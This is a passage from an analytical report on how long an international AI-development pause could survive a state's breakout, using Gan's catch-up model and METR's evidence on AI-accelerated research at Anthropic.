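Catch-up time shrinks during the pause even though neither country's models improve, because both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that four times the research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement later starts with the same model capabilities but more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

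A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up much sooner, in 4.4 months at the start. In this case Gan assumes no diffusion, so the formula is short:

catch-up time = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d ÷ 12))

Here d is the number of months since the pause began, and 0.293 represents the six-month lag. The catch-up time is less than six months because the follower now has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. It is 2.37 months after one year of the pause and 1.22 months after two.

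### The margin after an expulsion

Gan does not model an expulsion, but his catch-up times can be combined with assumed delays. If the follower works in secret for three months before expelling the observers, and the leader then takes three months to restart, the leader's remaining margin is the catch-up time minus six months.

| Start of the secret advance | Catch-up time | Margin | Catch-up time, equal compute | Margin, equal compute |
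|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 6 months | 4.4 months | −1.6 months |
| After one year | 8.61 months | 2.61 months | 2.37 months | −3.63 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months | −0.26 months | 1.22 months | −4.78 months |

After two years, the follower in Gan's main example would catch up about eight days before the leader restarted, because of its secret head start. If the follower had expelled the observers on the day it began, the leader would still have had 2.74 months to spare. If the follower had equal compute, a six-month delay would be too long from the first day of the pause.

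The response could take more or less than three months. The leader could restart without waiting for the Security Council or any other government, but it would first have to decide that the expulsion meant a breakout rather than, say, a fear of spies.

The follower might also attempt a breakout without expelling the observers. In Gan's example, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching one in time. It works because the follower would lose enough if caught that the attempt isn't worth the risk. If the follower tried anyway, it would succeed about two times in three with the observers still in place.

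### Assumptions behind the figures

The most solid result is that the window shrinks while compute grows. The number of months is much less certain, because Gan fitted his model to the AI Futures Project's judgments of the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. Only the later decline is the model's own result. The lag is at least close to current estimates, including one cited in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan also tried a slower scenario in which the leader needs 36 months instead of 18 to cover the scale, and the catch-up time after two years barely changed, at 5.80 months.

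This is a single-author working paper. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and that he checked the output himself. Other researchers would need to reproduce the figures before a government relied on them.

Being overtaken may also matter less than the model assumes. If the follower advances from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower passes the leader after a year, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The breakout therefore hurts the leader only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use its better models before either country reaches the top. A follower with equal compute would be a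 more lasting threat, since its research would not be slower.

The leader could break the agreement too. Gan's main example assumes the follower would then have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, it could fall to 7.02 months after one year and 3.86 months after two, which is less time than the leader would have.

Then there is the question of whether a government would respond at all. Restarting would mean returning to a race that the agreement was meant to prevent. In Gan's example, the leader restarts because it would recover more strategic value than it would lose through extra cost and risk:

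(1 − 0.4) × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, compared with (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.4 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8

On the left, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race and would then hold half of a strategic prize worth 4. On the right, the leader spends 0.6 more on development and raises the risk of losing everything else, which is worth 1, by 20 percentage points. Gan acknowledges that the values of 4 and 1 are not based on evidence.

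In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which assumes much higher risks, the threat to restart would not at first deter a breakout. Gan calculates that a race from the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would therefore rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, and a follower would have nothing to fear from being caught. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

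### The measured pace of AI progress

Gan's scenario assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Researchers disagree about how far this has already happened.

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

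| Model | Release | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the length doubled about every five months. At that rate, it would more than double during the six months of secret work and response in the example above. But the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection.

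METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

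Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

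A doubled pace of progress could lead to an even faster one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that progress depends on compute for experiments and training as well as on researchers' work. To double overall progress, AI would therefore have to speed up the researchers much more, perhaps tenfold, and the resulting models could then speed them up further. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, describes the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year as "naive". Infobae reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR considered this very weak evidence.

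AI does much worse on ordinary research work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. He found that models at Google succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, even after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark trends implied tasks more than 30 times as long. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

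METR also found limits when it gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already spent nearly two years improving. The two best models achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI could not yet develop its own successor unaided and that reaching that point was "not inevitable".

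These findings are compatible because a model that fails at most long tasks on its own can still save a great deal of time for a researcher who directs it and checks its work. METR found that research at Anthropic advanced mainly in this way, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. There is fairly good evidence of a real acceleration at one company, but weaker evidence that it will compound. METR saw no major obstacle over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

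If a follower in Gan's model could research and copy twice as fast, his equations imply it would catch up about 6.7 months after the pause starts instead of 12. The margin in the expulsion example would shrink from six months to less than three weeks. It is unknown whether a follower could match the acceleration at Anthropic.

### Jumps before, after or without an expulsion

A state would expel observers before making its largest gains if it needed its declared data centres for a forbidden run, because it could not use them for that while observers were measuring their activity. The expulsion would then come near the beginning of the breakout, as it did in North Korea in 2002, and most of the catch-up time would remain. But progress might be slow at first and then very fast. In Gan's scenario, the leader covers the second half of the scale in only 3 of the 18 months, so a government that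 waited for clear signs of danger could have little time left.

The jump in capability could also come before the expulsion. Companies already keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's assessment covered three internal Anthropic models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have believed that the overall pace had not changed. A state with a secret model like these might expel observers to prevent them from finding it. Other governments would then be responding to a finished model, and restarting their own research might not restore their position.

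A state could also make a jump without expelling anyone, by using a hidden data centre or putting permitted models to work on AI research. If Anthropic accelerated without faster growth in training compute, as METR's finding suggests, observers who only tracked that growth would have missed the acceleration. They would have needed to see test results for unreleased models, or to talk to researchers, as METR did.

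### Terms that could buy time

Gan estimates how long an agreement could last if its terms never changed. As the catch-up time falls, monitoring has to find a breakout sooner to deter it, which costs more. In his main example, the two countries would no longer find monitoring worth the cost after month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. Plan A's pause, by comparison, would last five years. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, when the pause would end too soon for a new breakout to succeed. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

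An agreement could require states to give notice before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months' notice and would allow a state to leave only because of extraordinary events, as under the NPT. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre, and he wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. He cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, according to which the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre will take 12 months. If construction becomes faster, four months' notice would be too long.

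Finke's notice period is therefore meant to let members leave quickly enough, and it gives them little protection against one another. A member that already has large data centres could expel the observers and begin training on the day it gave notice. If it did so at the start of the pause, a follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, soon after the notice expired. If it did so a year later, the follower would need only 2.37 months. A longer notice would help only if the departing state honoured it, and Finke warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

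Governments could save more time by agreeing on their response in advance. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting would shorten the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay would shorten it to 10.9. The agreement could allow the other side to resume training two weeks after an expulsion unless the observers had returned. In the expulsion example, this would turn the shortfall after two years into a margin of more than two months. But a spy scandal or a false alarm could then restart the race automatically. Governments could reduce that danger by using the two weeks to prepare chips and staff without starting to train, though the side that expelled the observers might mistake the preparations for a breakout.

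Monitoring devices could also each send a coded signal every hour, so that a missed signal would raise an alarm even if nobody announced an expulsion. The signals would not reveal a hidden data centre, where a three-month head start would most likely occur. If 1,000 devices each failed once in ten years, there would also be about two false alarms a week. Governments might learn to ignore the alarms, or they might punish a state for a power cut.

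The window shrinks because compute grows, so limiting that growth would help preserve it. Gan finds that if compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If compute stopped growing when the pause began, his equations imply that a follower with equal compute would need about 5.1 months to catch up whenever it started, instead of 1.22 months if it started two years in. But the same chips run services for customers, so a freeze would deny the public much of the benefit of existing AI. It would also require monitoring chip factories, and better algorithms could still shorten the window.

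Jointly held controls over chips would be the quickest remedy. Finke describes proposals in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A response that might otherwise take months could take effect almost immediately, at least on the chips under joint control. But each government would be giving its rivals the power to switch off computers its economy might depend on, and they could use that power in an unrelated dispute. A state might also find a way around the controls on chips in its own territory. Finke hopes that governments will build such controls, but his recommendations assume that they do not exist.

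Better security at the leading laboratories might be easier to agree on, since each country could improve its own. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. But security would do little against a rival that relied on its own research, and it conflicts with Plan A's proposal to make AI research public. Public research would help other governments notice a breakout, but would also give the state breaking out more to copy.
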